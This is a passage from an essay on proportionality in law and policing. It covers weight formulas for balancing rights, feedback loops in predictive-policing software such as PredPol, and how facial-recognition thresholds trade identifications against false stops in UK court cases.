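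Sartor also assumes diminishing returns, like those in the reservoir example, so losing a tenth of the achievable privacy harms people who have half of it more than people who have nine-tenths.

Rough magnitudes leave room for arbitrary judgments, but earlier decisions limit them. Suppose a court has ruled that storing the DNA of everyone accused of a crime for ten years harms privacy more than it helps security. A government then proposes to store every citizen's DNA for 20 years. If this would triple the harm to privacy but only double the gain in security, the proposal must fail too, because any weights that made the harm outweigh the gain in the first case will also do so in the second. The court doesn't need to specify those weights, though people could still dispute whether the harm would triple and the gain would double.

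The Portuguese legal theorist David Duarte wants more precision. Silva Sampaio (2026), in *Los límites conceptuales de la fórmula positivista del peso de David Duarte*, explains and criticises his "positivist" version of the formula. Duarte drops the abstract weights, which he thinks have no basis in Alexy's own rules of balancing, and replaces the single fraction with two tests in sequence:

gains / losses ≥ 1, and then certainty / losses ≥ 1

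Separate tests prevent a good grade on one point from making up for a bad grade on another. Under Alexy's formula, a measure that seriously harms privacy for a light benefit can reach a tie if the harm is very uncertain, since (4 × ¼) / (1 × 1) is 1. The same measure fails immediately under Duarte's approach, because the gain is only a quarter of the loss.

However, the second test does not depend on the size of the benefit. Oddly, police would then need to be as certain before following a suspected murderer as before following a suspected shoplifter. Silva Sampaio also doubts that a measure is disproportionate whenever the degree of certainty is lower than the size of the loss.

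Duarte's scale has nine grades, from 1 to 256, each double the one before. With three grades, a third of the possible pairs of gain and loss are ties, but with nine grades only a ninth are. Silva Sampaio points out that having fewer ties gives courts more power to overrule legislatures. The more serious objection is that nobody can reliably distinguish nine levels of lost privacy.

### Do privacy and safety share a scale?

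No unit measures both privacy and safety, so nobody can say how many private conversations are worth one prevented burglary. Philosophers call such values incommensurable. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas concluded that, without rational standards, weighing such values happens "either arbitrarily or unreflectively", and the jurist Bernhard Schlink regarded balancing as ultimately subjective.

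Alexy replies that courts compare how much each loss matters under the constitution, rather than comparing privacy and safety directly. Both sides accept the constitution, even when they disagree about what it requires. In one of his examples, a satirical magazine had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and later a "cripple". A lower court awarded him damages, which the constitutional court considered a serious interference with free expression (4). It found that the first insult, part of a running joke about many public figures, did moderate harm at most (2), so damages for it were disproportionate (4/2 = 2). The second insult was a serious humiliation (4), and the court found no fault with damages for it (4/4 = 1).

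The case suggests that judges can give reasons for how they grade harms that have no price. It doesn't show that other judges would choose the same grades, and Alexy accepts that the grade for the first insult is debatable.

Even if judges agree on the grades, the numbers attached to them are arbitrary. Petersen points out that "serious" is worse than "moderate", but nothing makes it exactly twice as bad, and the scale could as well run 1, 10, 15. The choice of scale makes no difference if only severity counts, because any rising scale puts the grades in the same order, but it matters once the formula multiplies severity by reliability. Following the suspects on plausible evidence gave a tie on Alexy's scale. On the 1, 10, 15 scale, W is 10 / (15 × ½), or 1.33, and the measure fails.

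Petersen takes this as an objection to the formula's apparent precision, not to balancing itself. People constantly choose between things that can't be measured in the same unit, and judges do it in labour law and tort law without much controversy. The controversy is over whether judges, rather than an elected legislature, should have the last word.

Silva Sampaio takes a further reply from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who distinguishes measuring from comparing. Mozart was plainly more creative than a talentless painter, although they worked in different arts. If the painter improved little by little until he reached Michelangelo's level, it seems unlikely that any one small improvement would make the comparison impossible, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. Similarly, few people would hesitate to look briefly at a street camera to stop a massacre.

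But two options can be comparable even if neither is better and they aren't equal. Someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist may find neither better. If the two were exactly equal, a small pay rise for the lawyer would settle the choice, but it may not. Chang calls such options "on a par". Some conflicts between privacy and safety may be like this, and the weight formula has no value of W for them. A coarse scale is therefore adequate for clear cases, but in close ones the arithmetic can give an answer that the underlying judgments don't support.

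### Can rights survive being weighed?

Some critics, including the legal scholar Stavros Tsakyrakis, see proportionality as a threat to human rights. If a right is one consideration among others, a sufficiently important public aim can outweigh it, and people need their rights most when the government believes its aims are important.

Alexy answers that a right gains force faster than the interference grows. On a nine-grade scale that doubles at each step, life imprisonment for dropping a cigar stub gives a ratio of 256 to 1, whereas subtracting grades numbered 1 to 9 would give a difference of 8. Some interferences, such as publicly humiliating a disabled person, are so severe that hardly any reason could justify them.

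But the doubling applies to both sides, so a very serious threat to the public also counts as 256, which brings the ratio back down to 1 and leaves the decision to the authorities. The scale therefore protects people well against trivial aims, but much less well in an emergency.

Sartor offers firmer protection by using balancing to choose rules, which officials then apply without weighing each case. For example, an absolute ban on torture makes sense if torture is almost never justified and if officials who could make exceptions would do more harm through mistakes than the ban does in rare extreme cases.

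The threat may also be smaller in practice than in Alexy's theory. Lawyers often treat that theory as a description of German law, but Petersen disputes this after reading the judgments in which the constitutional court struck down a law at the balancing stage. Alexy's account fits disputes between private parties and rulings that uphold a law. When the court strikes a law down, more than 85% of its decisions rest on one or more of four narrower grounds:

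- The state should pay for the burden, as when the state of Hesse required publishers to give libraries free copies of expensive art books.
- The law pursues its aim inconsistently.
- The law fits its aim poorly, as when it required people who trim hooves to train as fully qualified farriers.
- The law causes unusual hardship for a small group.

Most of the remaining cases concern criminal law or procedure, where the court does weigh the public aim against the right. Even there it tends to make small corrections, such as shortening the list of crimes for which police may use a measure. The classification is Petersen's own, and another reader might sort some judgments differently.

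### Macnish and Thomsen on surveillance

In 2008, Poole Borough Council in England spent two weeks following a family to check whether they lived in the right area for a popular school. Macnish (2015) opens *An Eye for an Eye* with this case and argues that surveillance is ethical only if it is proportionate. He treats necessity as a separate requirement.

Macnish counts only some benefits when judging whether surveillance is proportionate. Catching parents who cheat and deterring others both count, but the watcher's enjoyment does not, however great it is, and neither does the chance of uncovering some other crime for which there is no evidence. If that chance counted, police could justify very intrusive surveillance of any burglar by saying that the burglar might also be a terrorist. When it is unclear whether the benefits outweigh the harms, Macnish would presume that the surveillance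 is disproportionate.

Thomsen defends a simpler, "teleological" account, on which surveillance is proportionate if it does at least as much good as harm compared with no surveillance. All benefits count, because even a minor one can be a reason to choose between two otherwise equal options. Thomsen also rejects the presumption against doubtful cases, because it would rule out even a harmless health monitor worn by a volunteer if the monitor might not produce useful data.

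Thomsen then argues that a separate proportionality test is superfluous if necessity means choosing the option, including doing nothing, with the best balance of good over harm. The table illustrates this with invented figures, listing benefit first and harm second.

| Option | Hunting the killer | Hunting the shoplifter |
|---|---|---|
| Bug every public space | 100 − 60 = 40 | 2 − 60 = −58 |
| Follow the suspects | 95 − 10 = 85 | 2 − 10 = −8 |
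| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The best option is to follow the suspects in the first case and do nothing in the second. An option that does more harm than good can never be the best, because doing nothing is always better. Thomsen would keep the simpler proportionality test only as a quick way to discard bad options early.

This version of necessity is stricter than the German court's. Following the killer is slightly less effective than bugging the city (95 against 100), so the microphones would pass the court's necessity test. They would also pass a balancing test that compared them only with doing nothing. Sartor describes a similarly strict form of balancing but would reserve it for choices that were unreasonable on the evidence available at the time, because a reviewer could otherwise use it to condemn almost any decision by imagining a slightly better one.

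Macnish and Thomsen disagree partly about what to call the tests, since both would reject the microphones in both cases. Their substantive disagreements are about which benefits count and how to decide close calls. If surveillance seems likely to do slightly more good than harm, on Thomsen's account it is better than doing nothing, while Macnish would refrain.

### Policing and armed conflict

Macnish borrows much of his framework from the ethics of war, but war has a looser standard for harming bystanders than policing does. In armed conflict, an attack on a military target is disproportionate if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive" compared with the military advantage. An army may therefore be allowed to destroy an ammunition depot knowing that the explosion will probably kill someone nearby. Police have a duty to protect the people around them, so they need a strong justification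 for any serious harm to a bystander. If they expected an arrest to kill the suspect's neighbours, they would normally have to wait or find another way.

The target's own interests also count for more in policing than in war. The philosopher Thomas Hurka describes the standard view of war as allowing soldiers to kill almost any number of enemy soldiers to save one of their own. Macnish doubts this even for war, and no similar rule applies to suspects. Bugging a shoplifter's home and recording every call would be disproportionate even if it affected nobody else.

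Macnish applies a separate principle to bystanders, the doctrine of double effect. Under this doctrine, police may never target bystanders, and may harm them incidentally only for a grave enough reason and while taking care to limit the harm. A tap on a murder suspect's phone also records the suspect's friends and relatives, which lawyers call collateral intrusion. The evidence against the suspect may justify listening to the suspect, but the police still have to justify intruding on everyone else on the line.

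## What side effects arise when police work is optimised?

Police departments have too few officers to patrol everywhere, and many use software to help choose where to send them. Crime-prediction software forecasts where crimes will occur, and patrol-allocation software assigns patrol cars to locations. Both need an objective, such as the number of predicted crimes near a patrol, the response time, the amount of crime deterred or the number of arrests.

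Preventing crime can conflict with detecting it and making arrests. If a patrol car scares off a burglar, there is no crime to detect and nobody to arrest. At a workshop in June 2024, the computer scientist Elissa Redmiles pointed out that a forecast may lead police to observe more crime and make more arrests without preventing any crime, according to the National Academies' *Key Considerations for Predictive Policing Technologies* (2025).

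None of these objectives has a term for stops and searches of innocent people, or for residents' fear of the police. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, cite links between heavier policing and worse mental and physical health, and add that more contact with police creates more opportunities for police violence. They also describe the case of Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no violent record. A Chicago police commander visited him in 2013 because a forecast had put him on a list of people likely to be involved in violence. McDaniel was later shot, and Redmiles cites the case as a prediction that may have helped cause what it predicted.

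Objectives for police work often leave out public trust. People who trust the police report more crimes, so recorded crime may rise, and an objective to reduce it can count that trust as a failure. Other side effects look like benefits to the department. A scheduling system in San Francisco had coverage as its objective. INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, reports that the system improved response times by 20% and raised income from traffic fines by $3 million a year, at drivers' expense.

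### How the objective moves the cars

Brandt, Dlugosch and colleagues (2022) compared two objectives in *Prescriptive Analytics in Urban Policing Operations*, using San Francisco police data from 2013. They divided the city into 300-metre squares, forecast thefts and assaults for each four-hour block, and had an optimiser place 5, 25 or 50 cars. One objective was coverage, the share of crimes within 500 metres of a car, used as a measure of deterrence. The other was the average distance from a crime to the nearest car, used as a proxy for response time.

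An example with one car shows how the two can differ. Suppose ten crimes a week occur along a straight road: four at the western end, three at a point 3 km along and three at a point 5 km along.

| Where the car waits | Crimes within 500 m | Average distance to a crime |
|---|---|---|
| Western end | 4 | 2.4 km |
| 3 km along | 3 | 1.8 km |

Optimising coverage puts the car at the western end, where it deters the most crime, while minimising average distance puts it 3 km along, where it can reach the other crimes sooner. In San Francisco, too, allocations generally did well on the objective they were optimised for and worse on the other.

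The choice of which crime to optimise for also changed where the cars were placed. San Francisco's downtown hot spot was smaller for assaults than for thefts, so an optimiser that maximised coverage of assaults needed fewer cars downtown and sent the rest elsewhere. With the best forecasts, the cars then covered fewer thefts but were closer to thefts on average. Brandt and colleagues also tried giving the two forecasts equal weight. Since thefts were more than three times as common, each assault then counted about three times as much as each theft.

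They considered it impractical to agree on weights for every type of crime. They suggested optimising for a few types and then examining the effects on everything else, including whether an allocation is biased against particular groups. Their own model left out bias and the possibility of crime moving to areas with fewer patrols.

### How patrols shape the next forecast

Forecasting software learns from police records, which omit any crime that nobody noticed or reported. This can create a feedback loop:

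1. Police record more crime in one neighbourhood, perhaps because they already patrol it more.
2. The software forecasts more crime there.
3. The department sends more patrols.
4. Officers notice offences that would have gone unrecorded elsewhere.
5. The new records enter the data, and the next forecast rises.

The best-known example is PredPol, a commercial system that Los Angeles and other US cities used. It adapts a model of earthquake aftershocks, on the theory that one burglary makes another nearby more likely for a while. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the forecast for an area at time t as

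f(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the area's background rate, and the sum runs over earlier incidents at times tᵢ. The parameter θ sets how strongly an incident raises the forecast, and ω sets how quickly that effect fades. An incident counts the same in the formula whether a resident reported it or a patrol found it by chance.

Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug crime in Oakland, California. They also estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas around them. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents. When they then assumed that police would record 20% more crime wherever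 the algorithm sent them, the forecasts for those places rose further and further above the rest.

One objection to the study was that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), Lum replied that the study used drug crime because health surveys measure drug use without relying on police data. Another objection was that people do not always take drugs at home. Lum answered that the feedback loop would arise even if the estimates of drug use were wrong.

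The Markup (2021) noted that the Oakland study had not used actual predictions, and analysed real ones. The National Academies report that in this analysis, the number of predictions rose with the share of Black and Latino residents in an area. This pattern shows whom the software targeted, but either differences in reported crime or a feedback loop could produce it.

### The urn model

Ensign and colleagues explained the loop with an urn of coloured balls. Each ball is a recorded crime, and its colour stands for a neighbourhood. Every day, a random draw from the urn determines where a single officer goes, and the ball goes back in. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour joins the urn.

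Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to neighbourhood A and 20% of visits to neighbourhood B. B has two-thirds of the crime, so by the paper's standard it should get two-thirds of the patrols. If each neighbourhood starts with ten records, the average trend is roughly as follows.

| Day | Records for A | Records for B | B's share of patrols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 250 | 20 | 40 | 67% |
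| 1,050 | 40 | 160 | 80% |
| 5,850 | 100 | 1,000 | 91% |

The patrols reach the right split after about eight months and then overshoot it, much as the reservoir agent did with the water. B has more crime per visit and also gets more visits, so its lead in recorded crime keeps growing.

Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets all the patrols, even if the two rates are 10% and 11%, but this can take a very long time. With those rates and the same starting records, B would have only about 61% of the patrols after 66 years. In their simulations with Oakland data, almost all the records in the urn came from one neighbourhood within 1,000 days, but those neighbourhoods had several incidents a day and old records were gradually removed from the urn.

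If the two rates are equal, the long-run split of patrols depends only on the starting records and chance. One Oakland area had 609 past incidents and another had 7, although estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the first area. Even if drug use had been the same in both, the first area would on average have kept 99% of the patrols.

Reports from residents weaken the loop because they also come from places without patrols. In the example with rates of 10% and 20%, if reports and discoveries have equal weight and both reflect the true rates, B's share settles at 73%, still above the correct 67%.

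The paper's remedy is to discard some of the crimes that patrols discover. If police go to one area 90% of the time, the software ignores 90% of the discoveries there and 10% of those in the other area. With this change, the urn model reached the correct split between the areas, and PredPol's forecasts fluctuated around it. But Ensign and colleagues warn that the remedy might not work if discoveries and reports don't match true crime rates.

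In *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022) scattered simulated crimes at random, and a feedback loop formed within ten simulated days. They attribute the loop to the choice of model, but their other tests suggest that the records added by patrols caused it. The loop disappeared when patrols added no records, and it was weak when most records would have existed without extra patrols.

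### Prediction and hot-spot policing in Baltimore

Departments without prediction software often use hot-spot policing, which sends patrols to places where recorded crimes cluster. It also relies on police records, so it can create the same feedback loop. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol with two hot-spot maps of Baltimore, one based on a month of records and the other on a year or more.

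Each simulation covered 300 days from January 2019 and used the city's real crime records. The researchers varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the crimes (all types or only aggravated assault) and the new data (only crimes that officers detected, or those plus a random 40% that residents reported). They ran each of the eight combinations 20 times. An officer had a 50% chance of detecting any crime in the same neighbourhood. Accuracy was the share of all crimes that officers detected.

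On average over the 300 days, PredPol was the most accurate system in seven of the eight settings. It had the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in five settings when measured by their share of police, and in six when measured by police relative to crime. It also spread officers most evenly among individual neighbourhoods in six settings.

Over time, however, inequality between neighbourhoods grew in all eight settings with PredPol, in six with the one-month map and in three with the map that used a longer history. By the last day, the map with the longer history was the most accurate system in six of the eight settings. Semsar and colleagues therefore warn that the ranking might change in a longer run.

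The direction of the racial bias depended on which crimes the data included. When PredPol used only aggravated assaults, patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods. When it used all crimes, they shifted towards white neighbourhoods in most settings, unlike in Oakland.

The simulation treated Baltimore's records as a complete list of crimes and applied the same reporting rate everywhere, which removed some of the bias that worried Lum and Isaac. It also assumed that patrols deter nobody, so it compared how well the systems find crime, not how well they prevent it.

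### Evidence from real patrols

The criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe argued at the 2024 workshop that the alternative to prediction "is not no policing". Sergeants have always sent extra officers to places they thought prone to crime, and their judgments were biased and hard to inspect. Ratcliffe's figures from Philadelphia, in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), also suggest that too little protection can do harm. Over half of the city's shooting victims were shot within two blocks of home, and more than 90% were not white.

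Reasonable evidence suggests that where police patrol affects crime. *Can increasing preventive patrol in large geographic areas reduce crime?* (2024), a review of earlier studies, concludes that patrols control crime better the more closely police target them at specific places and times. It is less clear how much forecasting software adds.

Ratcliffe and colleagues tested crime-forecasting software in Philadelphia by randomly assigning small areas to marked cars, unmarked cars, officers who only knew about the forecasts, or ordinary policing. Property crime fell by 31% where marked cars patrolled, but this amounted to about three fewer crimes over three months in three patrolled areas. Violent crime did not change. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that evaluates crime-prevention programmes, rates the trial "No Effects".

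*The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing* (2024), a systematic review by Youngsub Lee and colleagues, found 161 studies. Only six were in the two strongest categories of evidence, which required a test of actual policing. Those six found effects ranging from none to moderate, and only three considered whether crime had moved elsewhere. Most of the other 155 checked forecasts against past crimes, which cannot show whether acting on a forecast would have prevented crime. Lee told the workshop that prediction can help reduce crime, but that the evidence was not yet strong enough to offset concerns about it.

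Results outside trials have been discouraging. The R Street Institute's *What works in American policing part 6* reports that the Los Angeles police dropped PredPol in 2020, and that their inspector general found too little data to show that it had reduced crime. In Plainfield, New Jersey, almost none of about 23,600 predictions from the same company matched a reported crime. Deterrence is unlikely to explain so many misses, although a forecast would also look wrong if police prevented the crime it predicted.

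The results that the National Academies list for the six strongest studies include crimes, road accidents, hospital admissions and the cost of social harm. None of them measures wrongful stops or trust, so they can't show whether the benefits outweighed the side effects.

### Equal treatment and the total burden

Developers can also build fairness into the forecast. Semsar and colleagues describe a later version of PredPol's model with a penalty for treating demographic groups unequally, which made it somewhat less accurate. The designer still has to choose what "equal" means. Redmiles counted at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, which cannot all hold at once. For instance, if two neighbourhoods have different crime rates, police cannot give them both equal patrols per resident and equal patrols per crime.

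Fairness constraints compare groups with one another, so they can hold at any overall level of policing. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same population, and nine out of ten stops in each find nothing.

| Plan | Stops in A | Stops in B | Stops that find nothing | Equal stops? | Equal error rates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 100 | 100 | 180 | Yes | Yes |
| Heavy | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,800 | Yes | Yes |
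| Uneven | 100 | 50 | 135 | No | Yes |

A rule requiring equal stops allows the heavy plan but forbids the uneven one, even though the uneven plan stops fewer people in total than the light plan and makes no more stops in either neighbourhood. A rule requiring equal error rates allows all three plans. Defining the error rate as the share of innocent residents whom police stop doesn't solve the problem, because the rule would allow a share of 2% in both neighbourhoods or 40% in both.

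The Baltimore study's main measure of racial fairness has the same limitation. It compares neighbourhoods' shares of the police force, so a city could put ten times as many officers in every neighbourhood without changing the result.

To limit the total burden, designers would need something like a harm budget, such as a maximum number of stops that find nothing, or a penalty for each such stop. Police would have to record these stops for either to work. PredPol's model does not use such records because it learns only from crime incidents.

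## Can proportionality be built into policing and surveillance systems?

A cap on fruitless stops limits the harm that police software can do, but does not account for what the stops achieve. The legal test of proportionality covers both harm and achievement, and a designer can write each of its three parts as an optimisation problem. Let x be one way of using a surveillance system, including where it runs and how sensitive it is. Let E(x) be its effect on the aim, such as the number of wanted people it finds, H(x) the harm it does, and B(x) the value of what it achieves.

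| Part of the test | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Suitability | E(x) ≥ m | The system must have at least a minimum effect, m |
| Necessity | Minimise H(x), subject to E(x) ≥ E* − δ | Choose the least harmful option whose effect is within δ of the best available, E* |
| Balancing | H(x) ≤ kB(x) | Do at most k units of harm per unit of benefit |

Necessity then works like the slack rule for robots, and balancing like the ratio cap. Courts differ on how much slack, δ, to allow. In Germany a milder measure has to be equally effective, so δ is zero. The Court of Appeal of England and Wales used a looser test in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), a facial recognition case. The test is whether the police could have used a less intrusive measure "without unacceptably compromising the objective", which allows some loss of effectiveness but doesn't specify how much.

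### Two settings for one camera

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of people the police want to find. The High Court judgment *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) describes how it works in London. The software turns each face into a set of numbers and scores its similarity to the faces on the watchlist. A score above a preset threshold triggers an alert, and officers then compare the two images and decide whether to approach the person. A lower threshold finds more wanted people but produces more false alerts.

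Suppose 50,000 people walk past a camera and 20 of them are on the watchlist. The police can choose between two thresholds.

| | Setting A (low threshold) | Setting B (high threshold) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted people found | 18 | 14 | 4 |
| False alerts | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Faces scanned | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0 |

Setting A finds four more people and causes 45 more false alerts, or about 11 for each extra person. If every false alert leads to a stop, setting A is better only if one identification is worth more than about 11 false stops. If officers dismissed a third of the false alerts after looking at the images, the threshold would be 7.5 false stops.

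The result of the necessity test depends on δ. If δ is 3, only setting A is effective enough. If δ is 4, setting B is also effective enough, and the test selects B because it does less harm.

The result of balancing depends on which alternative the designer compares a setting with. Suppose an identification is worth five false stops, and the harm may not exceed the benefit. Setting A's 18 identifications are worth 90 false stops and it causes at most 50, so it passes when compared with doing nothing. Compared with setting B, however, it adds only four identifications, worth 20 false stops, and adds 45 false stops, so it fails. A designer who used only the ratio cap would approve setting A.

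Real systems seem to make fewer mistakes than this invented one. From January to early September 2024, London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) recorded one false alert for every 33,435 faces, which would be one or two in a crowd of 50,000. False alerts also become more common as the watchlist grows. In tests by the National Physical Laboratory, the Met's software wrongly flagged about one face in 60,000 with 1,000 people on the list, and one in 6,000 with 10,000. The Met could also reduce false alerts by looking for fewer people. Its watchlists averaged about 15,500 people between September 2024 and May 2025.

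The example's success rate is more realistic. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that over 470,000 people passed the cameras in a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, which led to 173 arrests. That is about one arrest per 2,700 people, while setting A identifies one wanted person per 2,800.

### Does it matter how many faces the cameras scan?

Both settings scan all 50,000 faces, so counting the scans as a harm doesn't affect the choice between them, but it can affect whether the police should use the cameras at all. If an identification is worth 20 false stops, setting A scores 310 and setting B scores 275 after subtracting the false alerts. If being scanned is a hundredth as bad as being wrongly stopped, the scans together count as 500 false stops. Both totals then fall below zero, and the best option is to leave the cameras off.

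One of the arguments in the *Bridges* case concerned this kind of multiplication. South Wales Police had used facial recognition on a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and at an arena in March 2018. Ed Bridges, a local resident, argued that the court should count the intrusion on everyone present, including people the police had no interest in, whose loss of privacy is called collateral intrusion.

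The Court of Appeal rejected the argument. The software had discarded Bridges's data almost instantly, no officer had seen his details, and nobody had spoken to him. The judges considered the effect on him negligible, and thought the same effect on other people did not give it more weight. "It is not a question of simple multiplication," they wrote, adding that the balancing exercise "is not a mathematical one".

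The ruling on proportionality did not decide the case. The court had already found the police's use of the system unlawful because their policies gave officers too much freedom to choose who went on the watchlist and where the cameras went. The proportionality ruling also concerned only one man and two occasions. The judges accepted that when somebody challenges a general policy, it may be right to consider its effect on everyone it affects.

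If a scan does no harm, the court's conclusion follows even if the harm is multiplied by 50,000, because the total is still zero. If a scan does a little harm, disregarding the number of people requires a further argument, such as that slight harms to many people never add up to a serious one.

Official guidance does not settle the question. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) oversees the use of covert powers by the UK's police and intelligence agencies. In *Proportionality Guidelines* (IPCO's TAP, 2022), its Technology Advisory Panel, whose advice is not IPCO policy, asks decision-makers to consider whether an intrusion multiplies, adds up or stays constant as it reaches more people. In one of the panel's examples, a camera on a building stores an image of everyone who comes to the door, so collateral intrusion grows with each visitor. If the camera immediately discards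 images of people who are not of interest, the intrusion hardly grows. This supports the Court of Appeal's emphasis on deletion.

The Met's own policy nevertheless advises authorising officers that facial recognition is less likely to be proportionate the more people it affects. The 2026 High Court case did not settle the question, because the claimants chose not to argue proportionality. The judges, Holgate and Farbey, only restated the Court of Appeal's view, describing proportionality as "a matter of judgment not multiplication".

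### Who sets the exchange rate?

Choosing a threshold means deciding, at least roughly, how many false stops an identification is worth. An officer who picks setting B in the example accepts that an identification is worth no more than about 11 false stops. In practice the police make this choice. In July 2024 the Met, not a court, raised its threshold from 0.6 to 0.62 and then to 0.64.

A single rate also treats all identifications alike. The Met's list of eligible offences runs from theft to terrorism. If the four extra people found by setting A are shoplifters, 45 false stops may seem far too many. But few people would object if one of the four is a kidnapper whose victim is still missing. The UK government's consultation on new rules, which opened in December 2025, asked whether police should need a minimum level of harm before they can use such technology, according to techUK's *Home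 Office launches consultation on legal framework for police use*.

The harm from false stops varies as well. In February 2024 the Met's cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works with young people at risk of violence, to his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers doubted they had the right man but still questioned Thompson and made him prove his identity. When he declined to give his fingerprints, they threatened him with arrest. Close relatives of wanted people may face this risk repeatedly, so the average harm per stop understates the burden on them.

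Designers of other police software have had to decide in advance how to weigh one kind of error against another. Durham Constabulary's Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) forecast how likely an arrested person was to reoffend within two years. Its designers treated underestimating the risk from a dangerous person as a worse error than overestimating the risk from a harmless one, so they deliberately built the tool to produce more overestimates. Officers who used its forecasts were relying on that judgment, whether or not they knew about it.

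### Alternatives and harms missing from the data

An optimiser can compare only the options its designers give it. Suppose most of the 20 wanted people are living at addresses the police already have. Two officers on foot might find 14 of them without scanning anybody, making both camera settings unnecessary, but software that chooses between A and B would still pick one. The IPCO panel therefore asks what other methods the applicant has considered, and why the police aren't using any that have worked before.

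Some harms of facial recognition do not appear in the camera's records. Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch and the other claimant in the 2026 case, decided not to attend a demonstration at the King's Coronation after the Met announced that it would use facial recognition there. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when a measure discourages people from exercising a right. A system that counted each scan as a harm would record less harm when protesters stayed at home, because it would scan fewer faces.

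Small intrusions can also add up across deployments that each pass the proportionality test separately. A commuter who passes a fixed camera twice a day, 230 working days a year, is scanned 460 times. A daily limit on scans would not prevent this. A yearly limit for each person might, but to enforce it the system would have to recognise people it had scanned before, and the Met's software deletes unmatched faces immediately. Deleting them protects privacy at each scan but makes the cumulative intrusion hard to measure.

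People also adapt to surveillance. The Met normally announces deployments in advance, so wanted people can avoid them. If half of the 20 stay away, setting A finds nine people and setting B seven, while the number of false alerts hardly changes. Each extra identification then comes with 22.5 false alerts, twice as many as before. Innocent people adapt too. Carlo described seeing police try to stop a passer-by whose face was covered, and said an officer told her that this was "suspicious activity". The judges refused to admit that statement because it was irrelevant to the legal question. Such a stop would not appear in a count of false alerts, because the camera produced no alert.

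Keeping a deployment secret could reduce evasion, but it would make the claimed benefit harder to check. For example, if an informant tells the police that a suspect will pass through a certain station, the police may have good reason to expect an arrest but can't publish the evidence without exposing the informant. Passengers could not review the decision, though an outside body with access to the evidence still could.

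### Reasons for stopping a particular person

Officers cannot explain to Thompson why they stopped him in particular by citing a good ratio of identifications to false alerts. About one in four alerts is correct under setting A (18 of 68), and about three in four under setting B (14 of 19). Neither rate makes an alert a sufficient reason for an arrest, and the Met's policy is that officers should make further enquiries first, unless the situation forces them to act.

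Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue for a similar standard wherever an institution uses AI to make claims about people. They say a person should have a real chance to challenge such a claim, and that success across a population is not enough to justify how the institution treats that person. They add that a proportionality assessment should count the benefits of relying on an inference only as far as evidence supports the inference. Facial recognition does relatively well by this standard because an officer can check an identity within minutes, whereas an officer making a stop has no comparable way to check a forecast that someone will commit a crime.

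The duty to give reasons also limits what an optimiser can decide alone. The optimiser could record that setting B had the highest score, but a person challenging the stop would need to know why they were on the watchlist, or why the officer thought they resembled someone who was.

### Rules a machine can check

The Met rewrote its policy in September 2024, and the new version includes many rules precise enough for software to check. To identify crime hotspots, for instance, the Met divides London into hexagons with sides of 200 metres. It scores each one by the number and seriousness of its crimes over three years and the number of days on which they occurred, and adjusts the score for the surrounding hexagons. An area counts as a hotspot if its crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising, is in the top quarter for that part of London.

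| Requirement in the Met's policy | Can software check it? |
|---|---|
| The cameras are in a crime hotspot or on a route into it | Mostly, but officers may also identify hotspots from "operational experience" |
| Everyone on the watchlist belongs to a permitted category | Partly. A court warrant is a matter of record, but "reasonable grounds to suspect" calls for judgment |
| The system deletes unmatched faces at once and the watchlist within 24 hours | Yes |
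| Officers take account of sensitive places, such as clinics and places of worship | Partly. A map can show a clinic, but not what visitors fear the police will learn |
| No less intrusive method would achieve the aim | No, unless someone lists the other methods and estimates their effects |
| The deployment strikes a fair balance between people's rights and the police's aims | No |

The officer who authorises a deployment has to work through suitability, necessity and balancing in that order, and must refuse if the use would be disproportionate. The checkable rules narrow the officer's choice but do not replace it. They also depend on their inputs, so a hotspot rule based on recorded crime can be subject to the same feedback loop that affects patrol forecasts.

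Carlo and Thompson argued that the policy still left officers too much freedom over where to put the cameras. Holgate and Farbey found the policy lawful, though Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that an appeal was planned. The different outcomes in 2020 and 2026 suggest that written limits on "who" and "where" can help make a system lawful, but neither case established that a deployment within those limits is proportionate.

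Some legal theorists hope to automate more of the reasoning without using numbers. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method based on defeasible rules, which hold unless a stronger reason overrides them. For example, a rule might allow cameras in the search for a kidnapper, an exception might forbid them outside a clinic, and another might allow them there if the victim was inside. Such rules would not need an exchange rate between competing interests, but somebody would still have to decide which reasons override which. The paper leaves the formal model and the algorithms to future work.

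### New rules in Britain and the European Union

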